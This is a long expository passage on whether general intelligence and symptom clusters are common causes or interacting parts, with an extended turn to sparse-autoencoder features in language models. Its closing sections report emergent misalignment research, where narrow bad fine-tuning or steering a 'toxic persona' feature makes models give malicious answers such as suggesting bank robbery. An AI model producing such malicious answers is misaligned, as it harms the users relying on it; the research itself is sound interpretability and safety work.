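Following people over time can show that one ability or symptom tends to change before another, but an experiment can show more directly whether the first affects the second. If several measures correlate only because of a common cause, forcing one of them up should leave the others unchanged, but if the measures affect one another, the others should change too.

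The mutualism model with 16 processes and couplings of 0.05 gives an idea of how far they should move. Suppose that training holds one process a unit above its usual level. Each of the other 15 gets 0.05 units of extra help from it, and they also help one another as they rise. If each of them ends up higher by $d$, it receives a further $0.05d$ from each of the other 14:

$$d = 0.05 + 14 \times 0.05\,d, \qquad d = \frac{0.05}{0.30} = \frac{1}{6}$$

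All 16 processes vary equally across people, so raising one by a standard deviation raises each of the others by a sixth of a standard deviation. That is only a third of the increase one might expect from their correlation of 0.51.

An effect of this size is easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

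$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For an effect of 1/6, that is about 565. With 50 people per group, the chance of detecting the effect is about 13%. Averaging the 15 untrained tests lowers the requirement to about 310 per group, but few training programmes raise an ability by a whole standard deviation. If a programme raises it by 0.3, each of the others should rise by 0.05, and detecting that on a single test takes about 6,300 people per group. Small trials that find nothing are therefore very weak evidence against mutualism.

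The benefits should also fade when practice stops. In the model, an ability that practice has pushed above its resting level sinks back to that level, which depends only on the ceilings and the couplings. Only training that changes a ceiling or a coupling would have a lasting effect.

### Training and schooling

Psychologists call improvement on tests that resemble the trained task near transfer, and improvement on quite different tests far transfer. They have studied working memory most, because it correlates strongly with *g*. In a common exercise, people watch a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a few steps back. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Au and colleagues, 2015) combined 20 studies of such exercises and found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations on reasoning tests.

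Larger reviews have been less encouraging. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) covered 87 publications. Training improved performance on other working memory tasks, but studies whose control groups had also done some activity gave no convincing evidence of gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses, including some of music, chess and video games. The average far transfer was zero once the researchers corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

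A defender of *g* would expect this, since practising one task should not change a person's general ability. Van der Maas and colleagues had also warned in 2006 that training working memory or processing speed might not raise general intelligence, because a process can load highly on *g* without having much influence on other abilities. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues added that mutualism needs only sparse and weak interactions, which they considered important because transfer between abilities is often weak and limited to related ones.

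However, sparse links do not remove the problem. If only a few abilities help each other, those links have to be stronger to produce correlations of a realistic size. One version of the model has four groups of four processes, with couplings of 0.125 within groups and about 0.031 between them. In this version, raising one process by a standard deviation raises the others in its group by 0.24 and those in other groups by 0.14. The average is 0.16, almost the same as with equal couplings. Grouping the abilities makes near transfer stronger than far transfer, as it is in practice, but the model still predicts some far transfer.

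The reviews rule out large far transfer but probably not an effect this small. If a few weeks of practice raise working memory by 0.3 standard deviations, unrelated abilities should rise by only about 0.04, and the corrections for placebo effects and publication bias are too inaccurate to distinguish that from zero. It is also unclear how often the training improves working memory itself rather than just teaching people tricks for the exercises. The null results therefore do not refute mutualism, but they leave it without what would have been its best experimental support.

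School lasts much longer than any training programme. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. But a higher IQ score does not necessarily mean a higher *g*. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) used data from 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten varied tests at about 70. It allowed for intelligence at 11 and compared models in which education raised *g*, raised particular skills directly, or did both. The model with direct effects on particular skills and none on *g* fitted best.

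The result supports a common-cause theory in which schooling improves skills but does not change general ability. It is somewhat harder to explain under mutualism. With equal couplings, schooling that raised the ceiling for one ability by 1 unit would raise that ability by 1.14 units and every other ability by 0.19. The scores should then show a small general gain as well as the specific one.

This is a weak test for two reasons. If education affects many skills directly, a model with enough separate effects can absorb a small general gain. A general gain could also have faded, because the later tests came about half a century after most participants had left school. Another limitation is that participants or their families chose how long they stayed at school, and adjusting for one test at age 11 may not remove every difference between those who left early and those who stayed.

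### Damage to one part of the brain

A brain lesion can lower an ability much more than training can raise it. In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) argue that measures of model fit cannot settle what causes the positive manifold, and that researchers should test the causal connections each theory requires. They examined focal lesions of the cortex, which damage one limited area, and concluded that these cause local deficits rather than a decline in every ability.

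Protzko and Colom see this as evidence against mutualism, network models, and sampling theories in which tests share processes. They consider it consistent with hierarchical and bifactor models of *g*, and possibly with one form of Thomson's theory of bonds. In a bifactor model, for example, a lesion can destroy the specific part of one ability and leave *g* intact.

The simplest mutualism model fails this test badly. If a lesion destroys one of the 16 processes, the other 15 lose its contribution and settle at 3/(1 − 14 × 0.05) = 10 instead of 12. With the ceilings that van der Maas and colleagues used in their simulation, the standard deviation of each ability is about 0.68, so every surviving ability would fall by almost three standard deviations. Any clinician would notice a drop that large.

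Van der Maas and colleagues had given a possible answer fifteen years earlier. If a skill stops depending on short-term memory once it becomes automatic, later damage to that memory will leave the skill intact, even though the two remain correlated across people.

This is psychologically plausible, but the equations do not allow it. If the couplings disappeared in adulthood, each ability would fall back to its own ceiling, lowering the average from 12 to 3, and the correlations would disappear too. The defence needs the extra assumption that people keep what they have learned after the help that made it possible has ended. With that assumption, the theory also predicts that the same damage should affect other abilities much more in a young child than in an adult. Testing this would be difficult, partly because young brains can reorganise after an injury.

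Local deficits show that adult abilities can fail separately. This is not strong evidence for *g* either, because it would also be true if *g* were only a summary. Some focal lesions have broader effects. Damage to particular frontal and parietal areas, and to the fibres that connect them, tends to accompany lower general intelligence. Defenders of *g* could locate a common cause in these areas, but many tests may simply draw on them, which is how Kovacs and Conway explain *g*.

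### Treating insomnia

The largest experiment on symptoms concerns sleep. Psychiatrists have traditionally seen poor sleep as a consequence of mental disorder. If it is also a cause, treating it should relieve other symptoms. Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*, with 3,755 students with insomnia at 26 British universities. They randomly assigned half the students to an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, with six sessions of about 20 minutes each. The others continued with their usual care, which for most was probably little or none.

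| Outcome at week 10 | Difference from usual care, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Insomnia | 1.11 lower |
| Depression | 0.48 lower |
| Anxiety | 0.33 lower |
| Hallucinations | 0.24 lower |
| Paranoia | 0.19 lower |
| Mania | 0.31 higher |

The differences in paranoia and hallucinations were still present at week 22. If a general proneness to psychosis caused both the insomnia and the paranoia, and the therapy changed only sleep, paranoia should not have improved. The trial is therefore evidence against a strict common-cause model. The improvement in paranoia was about a sixth of the improvement in sleep, so a treatment that works very well on its target can still have only small effects on other symptoms.

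The depression figure is harder to interpret because the depression questionnaire includes a question about sleep. The rise in mania scores may be a real harm, and people in the therapy group had about twice the odds of scoring above the cut-off for mania. But the mania questionnaire asks about cheerfulness, self-confidence and needing less sleep, so Freeman and colleagues suggest the rise may partly reflect better wellbeing.

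Freeman and colleagues also estimated how much of the therapy's effect on paranoia was due to better sleep. The therapy lowered paranoia by 2.27 points at week 10. Among people with the same insomnia score that week, it lowered paranoia by only 0.97 points, so better sleep accounted for about 58% of the effect. Sleep at week 3 accounted for 30% of the effect. Paranoia at week 3 accounted for only 3.8% of the later improvement in sleep, and they concluded that the evidence for reverse causation was weak.

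These percentages exaggerate the contrast. By week 3, the therapy had improved sleep by 0.61 standard deviations and paranoia by only 0.15, so there was much less change in paranoia to affect later sleep. Dividing each indirect effect by the early change behind it gives a fairer comparison. Each standard deviation of better sleep went with about 0.1 less paranoia later, while each standard deviation of less paranoia went with about 0.3 better sleep. On this rough calculation, the reverse link, from paranoia to sleep, was at least as strong. That would fit a theory in which symptoms influence one another, but it would also fit a common cause, because someone becoming calmer for another reason would improve on both measures.

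Half of the participants dropped out. At week 10, 61% of the control group answered the questionnaires, compared with 39% of the therapy group, and only 18% of the therapy group opened all six sessions. The main results held under several assumptions about the missing answers. But all the outcomes were self-reported, and students who knew they were getting a treatment may have expected to feel better. Most participants had only mild psychotic experiences. *Sleep and schizophrenia*, a later review, calls the trial the most definitive evidence to date that insomnia contributes to paranoia and hallucinations, but considers the lack of a clinical sample a key limitation.

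### Whether a treatment affects only one symptom

The argument from the insomnia trial assumes that the therapy acted directly only on sleep, but the course also included relaxation, mindfulness, positive mental imagery and setting time aside to reflect on the day. Any of these might reduce anxiety or paranoia directly. Treatments for the same symptom can also differ in how they work. In *Symptom-specific effects of cognitive therapy and behavior therapy for insomnia*, Blanken, Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues (2021) compared two therapies that both relieve insomnia but that researchers expect to act through different pathways.

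In a randomised trial, the antidepressant sertraline improved core symptoms of depression and anxiety within two weeks but made some physical symptoms worse. A total depression score would have hidden much of this, because the two effects partly cancel out.

Researchers have tried to separate the effects with network intervention analysis, which adds a variable to the symptom network for whether each person received the treatment. *Maintaining Outcomes of Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression* explains that symptoms with an edge to this variable count as directly affected, and symptoms linked only to those count as indirectly affected. Blanken and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 with data on insomnia treatment in people who also had symptoms of depression, which raises the question of whether mood improves because sleep does.

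Boschloo and colleagues applied network analysis to a randomised trial of Deprexis, an online depression programme, with 1,013 participants in *Symptom specific effectiveness of an internet based intervention* (2019). The programme improved seven of nine symptoms. The analysis suggested direct effects on guilt, poor concentration, fatigue and sleep problems, and indirect effects on the other three that improved. The programme also worked better for people who scored higher on the four directly affected symptoms, although those people had more room to improve.

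Randomisation supports the finding that seven symptoms improved, but it does not ensure that the effects are correctly divided into direct and indirect ones. Suppose that an unmeasured common cause, such as stress, raises insomnia and fatigue equally, and that each symptom also has influences of its own that vary as much as stress does. A treatment lowers insomnia by one point and does nothing else. Treated people with the same insomnia score as untreated people would have scored one point higher without the treatment. On average, half of that point comes from stress, so their fatigue is half a point higher. The network will therefore contain an edge between treatment and fatigue, as if the treatment caused fatigue, although a simple comparison of the two groups would correctly show no effect on fatigue.

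If the questionnaire measures insomnia with error, holding the score fixed does not hold insomnia fixed, so an effect on fatigue that occurs entirely through insomnia will look partly direct.

### Choosing targets from a network

If symptoms affect one another, treating the most influential one should help more than treating any other. Several groups now estimate a network for each patient and use its centrality scores to plan treatment. *Using network analysis to personalize treatment*, a 2025 proof-of-concept study of people with both a restrictive eating disorder and suicidal thoughts, used 21 days of data to build a network of eight symptoms for each patient. One patient's most central symptom was feeling fat. The suggested treatments for this were exposure, imaginal exposure and mindfulness, but the example plan also addressed skipped meals, suicidal thoughts, fear of weight gain and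 the importance the patient placed on weight. If such a patient recovered, researchers could not tell which change was responsible.

Larger trials are comparing this approach with standard therapy for eating disorders. The registry site PlainTrial lists as completed an 80-person trial at the University of Louisville, which was meant to test whether the approach was acceptable and feasible and to give a first indication of whether it worked. With 40 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.63 standard deviations or more. A 320-person trial began in January 2024 and is due to finish in February 2029, according to Tundra Space's *Innovations in Personalizing Treatment for Eating Disorders Using Idiographic Methods*. If its groups are equal and nobody drops out, it could reliably detect differences as small as about 0.31 standard deviations.

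Even if personalised treatment worked better, that would not show that centrality identified the right targets, because patients might benefit from any plan that concentrated on their own worst symptoms. A better test would give everyone the same kind of therapy and compare the most central target with the least central one. An experiment on chronic pain did this with six people, whose therapists did not know which target was which. Four of the six improved overall, but the researchers could not generally tell whether either target had worked better.

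Another possibility is that treatment works by weakening the links between symptoms, as Borsboom proposed. *Examining varying number of intervention-modules and change in individual networks* (2026) looked for such changes in young people who had recovered from depression or anxiety. Among the 69 who received online modules based on their own networks, completing more modules was not reliably associated with more change in the network. The networks also did not change reliably more in this group than in 68 people who received only their usual care. Real changes may be hard to detect because a network estimated from one person's ratings contains a lot of random error.

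The best place to intervene in a system is also not necessarily its most central part, or even the original cause of the problem. Van der Maas and colleagues mention that biologists sometimes clear a murky lake by removing most of its fish, which in some cases works better than reducing the fertilizer that probably made it murky. *Does Cognitive Bias Modification for Appraisals Change Symptom‐Cognition Relations in PTSD?*, a 2026 paper on post-traumatic stress, concludes that experiments have yet to test whether changing central symptoms consistently reduces the other symptoms in the network.

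### How separate genes can make *g* heritable

Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it at 0.5 to 0.8 for intelligence tests and for *g*. Mutualism can produce a heritable *g* from genes that each affect only one ability, so a heritable *g* does not require genes for general intelligence.

In the model, genes act on the ceilings. Each ceiling is a weighted sum of a genetic part, $G_i$, and an environmental part, $E_i$:

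$$K_i = c\,G_i + (1-c)\,E_i$$

If the two parts are independent and vary equally, the heritability of the ceiling is

$$h^2 = \frac{c^2}{c^2+(1-c)^2}$$

With $c = 0.6$, this is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. (The 2006 paper gives the heritability as $c^2$, but that would require an environmental weight of $\sqrt{1-c^2}$.) The final abilities are weighted sums of the ceilings, and genetic and environmental differences pass through the same couplings, so every ability and the total score also have a heritability of 0.69.

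The genetic parts of the abilities also become correlated. If the genetic parts of the ceilings are unrelated and all the couplings are 0.05, the genetic parts of any two final abilities correlate at 0.51, as do the abilities themselves. A twin study of these simulated people would find a strong genetic *g*, even though no gene affected more than one ceiling.

The mutualism model can also explain why the heritability of intelligence rises during childhood. If genes mainly affect the ceilings on growth, which matter little to early performance, their influence will increase with age. But a common-cause model with the same growth curves would predict the same rise.

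Mutualism has more difficulty explaining why tests with higher loadings on *g* also tend to have higher heritabilities. Arthur Jensen reported correlations above 0.5 between the two. Some psychometricians have criticised his method, but van der Maas and colleagues accepted that the pattern needed explaining. The mutualism model does not produce this pattern when genetic effects are independent. An ability that receives more help from other abilities has a higher loading, but that help transmits genetic and environmental differences in equal proportion, so the ability's heritability stays the same.

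This changes if the genetic parts of the ceilings correlate slightly. Suppose they correlate at 0.05, the environmental parts are unrelated, and every ceiling has a heritability of 0.5. An ability that received no help would also have a heritability of 0.5. In the model with 16 equal couplings, each ability combines all 16 ceilings. The small genetic overlaps add up while the unrelated environmental parts partly cancel out, so heritability rises to about 0.58. When couplings vary, abilities that receive more help therefore tend to have both higher loadings and higher heritabilities. In simulations, van der Maas and colleagues found that genetic correlations of 0.01 to 0.09 were enough to reproduce Jensen's pattern in most cases.

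They admitted that this weakens the original idea, since their model represents the traditional *g* account as correlated ceilings. The result is a hybrid in which interaction greatly strengthens a very weak common influence. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues described another explanation. They noted that Jensen's pattern depends largely on tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary and arithmetic, and that simulations by Kan could reproduce it with a model that includes the environment. A child with a small genetic advantage in reading may read more and get more encouragement, so the benefits of that reading will appear as genetic in a twin study. An advantage of this explanation is that it also allows for large environmental effects, such as the rise in IQ scores of about one standard deviation per generation.

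### Genomic studies

Researchers can now look for a genetic *g* without studying twins, by measuring hundreds of thousands of genetic variants. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021) did so in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, using seven tests with between 11,263 and 331,679 participants each. A single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in each test, but the share ranged from 9% to 95% across tests.

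A common cause would produce a strong genetic factor, but the model with independent genes gives a very similar figure, 51%. The effects of individual variants could be more informative. A variant that acts through a common cause should affect each test in proportion to that test's loading. In the mutualism model with equal couplings, a variant that raises the ceiling of one ability should affect that ability six times as much as any other. De la Fuente and colleagues found some variants associated with many tests and others with particular tests. But each variant's effect is so small that an uneven pattern is hard to detect, so some variants that appear general may act mainly on one ability.

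Mental disorders also share many genetic influences, but a single factor describes them less well. In *Genetic architecture of 11 major psychiatric disorders*, Grotzinger and colleagues (2022) found moderate to high genetic correlations among the disorders and summarised them with four factors: compulsive, psychotic, neurodevelopmental and internalizing, which includes depression and anxiety. A single general factor was of little use for describing the effects of individual variants or the disorders' links with other traits. A larger analysis of 14 disorders, published in 2025, identified five factors, which explained on average about two-thirds of each disorder's genetic variance.

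These results are evidence against one dominant genetic cause of all mental disorders. They fit both several narrower common causes and a network in which symptoms affect one another mostly within groups. For instance, genes that disturb sleep would be associated with depression if poor sleep leads to depression, even if they had no other effect on mood. Studies of whole diagnoses cannot distinguish these possibilities because they combine people whose symptoms may differ greatly.

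## Features in neural networks as possible summaries

Researchers can rarely change one ability or symptom in a person without changing others. In an artificial neural network, they can read and alter every internal number, so questions about hidden variables should be easier to answer there. A language model turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer are the network's activations. Some directions in these activations respond to something nameable, such as sarcasm or DNA sequences, and researchers call these directions features. A feature could be a variable that the network uses, or only a summary of several parts that tend to be active together.

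Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it with two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are

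$$z = \sigma(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

- $x$ is the list of activations for one token at one layer.
- $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, which is zero for most features on any given token.
- $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$.
- $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the activations.
- $W$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns weak signals into zeros.

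Training looks for the values that make the following sum as small as possible over a large amount of text:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The LASSO puts the same kind of penalty on the edges of a symptom network, and it raises a similar worry here, that the penalty favours sparse descriptions whether or not the neural network computes with sparse parts.

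Once researchers have a feature's direction $d_j$, they can steer the model. They add a multiple of $d_j$ to the activations, run the remaining layers as usual, and see how the output changes.

### A comparison with factor analysis

*Position* (2025) likens an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, to principal component analysis, the method behind the "dominant first eigenvalue". Extending the comparison to sparse autoencoders and factor analysis is an inference, but a fairly natural one, because both methods explain why many measured numbers vary together by supposing that a few hidden numbers influence them in each case.

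Factor analysis usually compares people who took the same tests, while a sparse autoencoder compares different texts passing through one network, so it is closer to analysing one patient's daily ratings than to analysing a survey. Factor analysis also uses fewer factors than tests, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually has far more features than the activations it describes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features to describe 2,304 activations, with between 80 and 320 features active at a time.

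Features also differ from *g* because the equation for $z$ gives a feature's exact strength, while nobody can calculate a person's exact value on *g* from a set of test scores. Because a feature is a formula applied to the activations, it is always a summary in one sense. The summary is incomplete, because a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations with some error, whereas a restricted Boltzmann machine can reproduce the probabilities of a Hopfield network exactly.

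It is an open question whether the network's later layers use the feature as a unit, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls features "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

### Where the parts of a network can interact

If interaction is to create a feature, some parts of the network must affect others. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) gives a way to define this for layers. Each layer reads the current activations, $h$, and adds an update, $g(h)$. After two layers the activations are

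$$h + g_1(h) + g_2\big(h+g_1(h)\big)$$

If the second layer did not receive the first layer's update, its own update would be $g_2(h)$. The part that requires both layers is therefore $g_2(h+g_1(h)) - g_2(h)$.

During a single pass through the network, this influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so there are no loops between layers. A small calculation with the mutualism model suggests how much difference that makes. Suppose the 16 processes stand in a line and each boosts the growth of only those after it, with the usual coupling of 0.05 and independent ceilings. No pair then correlates above about 0.12, compared with 0.51 when influence runs both ways. Doubling the coupling raises the correlation between the last two processes to about 0.47, but the first two still correlate at only 0.10. Growth always stops, however strong the couplings, because every chain of influence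 ends at the last process.

One-way influence can therefore make features correlate, but a self-sustaining state needs a loop. A language model creates a loop when it writes, because it adds each new token to its input. A sarcastic opening, for example, can make the next sentence more likely to be sarcastic too. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built an experiment on symptom-like features around this kind of loop in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*.

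Parts can also shape one another during training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its errors. This is the closest parallel to mutualism. The best-studied example is the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns. After reading A B C A B, a model with an induction head can predict C. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the induction head depends on an earlier component that writes information about each token into the position after it. The position of C then contains information about the B before it, which the induction head can look for.

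Induction heads appear abruptly during training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues investigated why in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) by training small two-layer networks on a matching task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then a third character of the same kind as one of them, and the network had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

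The researchers then repeated the training with some parts of the computation fixed in finished form from the start. They identified three parts that have to develop together: passing on information from the previous token, finding the match, and copying the label to the output. When the other two parts were fixed, the network learned to copy smoothly, without a plateau, and to match almost as smoothly. Adding more kinds of character made only matching harder to learn, and adding more labels made only copying harder, but either change delayed the whole skill.

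Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the output depends on the product of three learned quantities. If each is a single number with a target of 1, the first one grows at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

and the other two follow matching equations. If all three start at 0.1, they need about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5 and only 1.4 more to reach 0.9. Their product, which determines performance, stays below 0.13 for most of that time and then shoots up to 0.73. If $b$ and $c$ are at 1 from the start, $a$ reaches 0.5 after only 0.6 units. The dependence is stricter than in the mutualism model, where an ability can reach its own ceiling without help. Here, a part learns nothing at all if either of the others is at zero.

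Later work by the same group found competition as well as help. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), characters kept the same labels throughout training, so two strategies could succeed. The network could copy the label shown beside the matching character, or recall the character's usual label and pick it out from the labels shown. Copying appeared first, but recall later replaced it.

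The two strategies shared most of the network's second layer. On data that only copying could solve, a new network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to recall. In a stricter test, they used second layers from networks trained only on recall. These helped if they came from the middle of training, after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences, but not from earlier or later. Recall therefore helps copying develop for a while and then crowds it out, much as abilities do in versions of mutualism with limited resources.

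Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, tested the links between skills by preventing a network from learning one of them. They trained small networks to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, whereas people work from the units upwards. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training data with a random one, the networks never learned the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The random digits might have disrupted training in general, so the researchers also trained networks on correct answers but ignored errors on the thousands digit. These networks still got about 90% of the lower digits wrong, as they would by guessing.

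Some effects were negative. In another task, networks learning to recognise equal numbers temporarily became worse at comparing numbers with different thousands digits.

These experiments show that parts and skills affect one another's development, but not that this produces a general factor. Mutualism would also predict that, among many networks trained from different starting points, those with one well-developed part tend to have other well-developed parts.

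Language models show something like a positive manifold, since models that do well on one benchmark, or standard set of test questions, tend to do well on others. A known common cause is scale, the model size and amount of training text that developers choose. Increasing both improves most skills. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with each other and with scale, their partial correlation with scale held fixed is (0.9 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. The remainder could come from coupling between skills or from other shared causes, such as better training data. Correlations between models are therefore a poor way to look for coupling. Researchers can measure coupling directly by training a model on one skill and testing it on another, or by blocking a skill, as Zhao and colleagues did.

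### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

The features that an autoencoder learns often depend on how many the researcher asks for, which should not happen if features were units of the network. A feature in a small dictionary (the set of features an autoencoder learns) may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters.

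Features can also merge. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might contain six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might contain nine, one for each combination. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and each has a strength of 1. Describing a blue square with both features takes a total strength of 2, but a single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of only 1.41 to give the same activations. If blue squares are common and there is room in the dictionary, the combined feature therefore lowers the penalty on strengths without making the reconstruction worse.

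To see how often a feature combines simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Many of the directions broke down into simpler ones that made sense. A feature for Einstein, for instance, was partly a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionaries lacked, while others duplicated what was already there. They concluded that making dictionaries larger is unlikely to produce one correct list of features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

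Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) disagree in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sums of a few features from a fixed list, or dictionary, and the features occur in enough different combinations, then that dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that described the activations exactly would sometimes need at least twice as many features for one text. They also show that, under similar assumptions, a dictionary that is too small will pick up the most common features first, so different dictionaries should share many features.

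Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Some broad features disappeared as dictionaries grew. They came back at the largest sizes, as the theory predicts.

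This is good evidence that, although some features split, many are more than accidents of dictionary size. But a stable feature could still be only a summary. The *g* factor is also stable across test batteries, and that doesn't show what it is. The features might be stable because the texts contain stable patterns, whatever the network does with them.

### Features in random networks

One can check this by looking for features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. To score each feature, they asked another language model to describe what the feature responds to, then use that description to recognise new examples.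 In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

The random copies had learned nothing about language, so their features must reflect patterns in the text that remain after the random calculations. Similarly, Shalizi found that one factor can describe random tables of positive correlations quite well. In both cases, a method yields hidden variables even though nothing produced them as units.

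But in trained models, features in later layers depended less and less on particular tokens, which suggests that they had become more abstract, while features in the random copies stayed tied to one token or a few. The scores don't capture this difference, and the more abstract features of trained models are less likely to be mere patterns in the text.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Some versions fixed the feature directions at random, and others fixed the patterns that activate each feature. A milder version let the directions move only within a set distance of their random starting points. These versions scored close to ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting particular concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and making targeted changes to the network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The milder version still leaves much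 room for learning, since only about 64% of each direction's squared length has to come from its random start. Even so, high scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own variables.

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones, which fits Peng and colleagues' theory about which features come first. The results also show that a dictionary can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the features that produced them.

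### Steering and broad misbehaviour

The strongest evidence that features are more than summaries comes from steering, because a mere summary should have no effects of its own. The best-known case concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model may start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code.

Researchers at OpenAI studied this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers about subjects such as health or car maintenance. One of the resulting models, asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank. From a dictionary of 2.1 million features, the researchers picked 1,000 that had become more active after this kind of training, and steered the model with each. Ten had especially strong effects.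 The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed such answers.

The result extends beyond one company's model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four openly available models. This made normal models misbehave in up to 62% of their answers and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

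In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a model read identical answers twice, once with a note that the speaker was reckless and once with a note that the speaker was cautious, and used the differences in its activations to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout the harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have prevented the model from learning that behaviour at all, rather than blocking a separate variable that spreads it to other subjects.

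All these experiments show that the directions have causal effects, but a direction can have effects without being a unit. Suppose a feature summarises four parts of the network, for hostility, deceit, sarcasm and illegal advice. Its direction is the sum of their four directions, so steering along it pushes all four parts and changes all four behaviours, whether or not the network ever uses the sum.

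### Changing one part at a time

Changing each part separately would distinguish the possibilities. The table gives an invented example with one behaviour for each of the four parts. If the feature is a unit, later layers use only the average of the four parts, and every behaviour depends on that average. If the parts are separate, each behaviour depends only on its own part. If they interact, each part also passes a tenth of its change to each of the others.

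| Change to the parts | The feature is a unit | Separate parts | Interacting parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four up by 1 | all behaviours +1 | all behaviours +1 | all behaviours +1.3 |
| Hostility up by 1 | all behaviours +0.25 | hostility +1, others 0 | hostility +1, others +0.1 |
| Hostility up by 1, deceit down by 1 | no change | hostility +1, deceit −1, others 0 | hostility +0.9, deceit −0.9, others 0 |

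Steering along the feature corresponds to the top row, where the three accounts look the same unless a researcher knows in advance how large the effect should be. The clearest test of a unit is to raise one part and lower another so that the average stays the same. If the feature is a unit, nothing should happen. Researchers would distinguish interacting parts from independent ones by raising one part and checking whether the others follow. If they do, holding the others at their original values should remove the extra effect.

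Wang and colleagues came close to this test by steering with each of their ten features separately. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. If one variable controlled all misbehaviour, the ten features should differ only in how strongly they change the behaviours, not in the proportions between them. The different patterns are therefore evidence against a single "misalignment" variable, although each of the ten features could still be a unit.

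Whether the ten features interact is still an open question. Wang and colleagues wrote that understanding how they affect one another may require deeper investigation. The features' directions overlap more than random ones do, so pushing one feature pushes the others slightly, even if none of them affects another.

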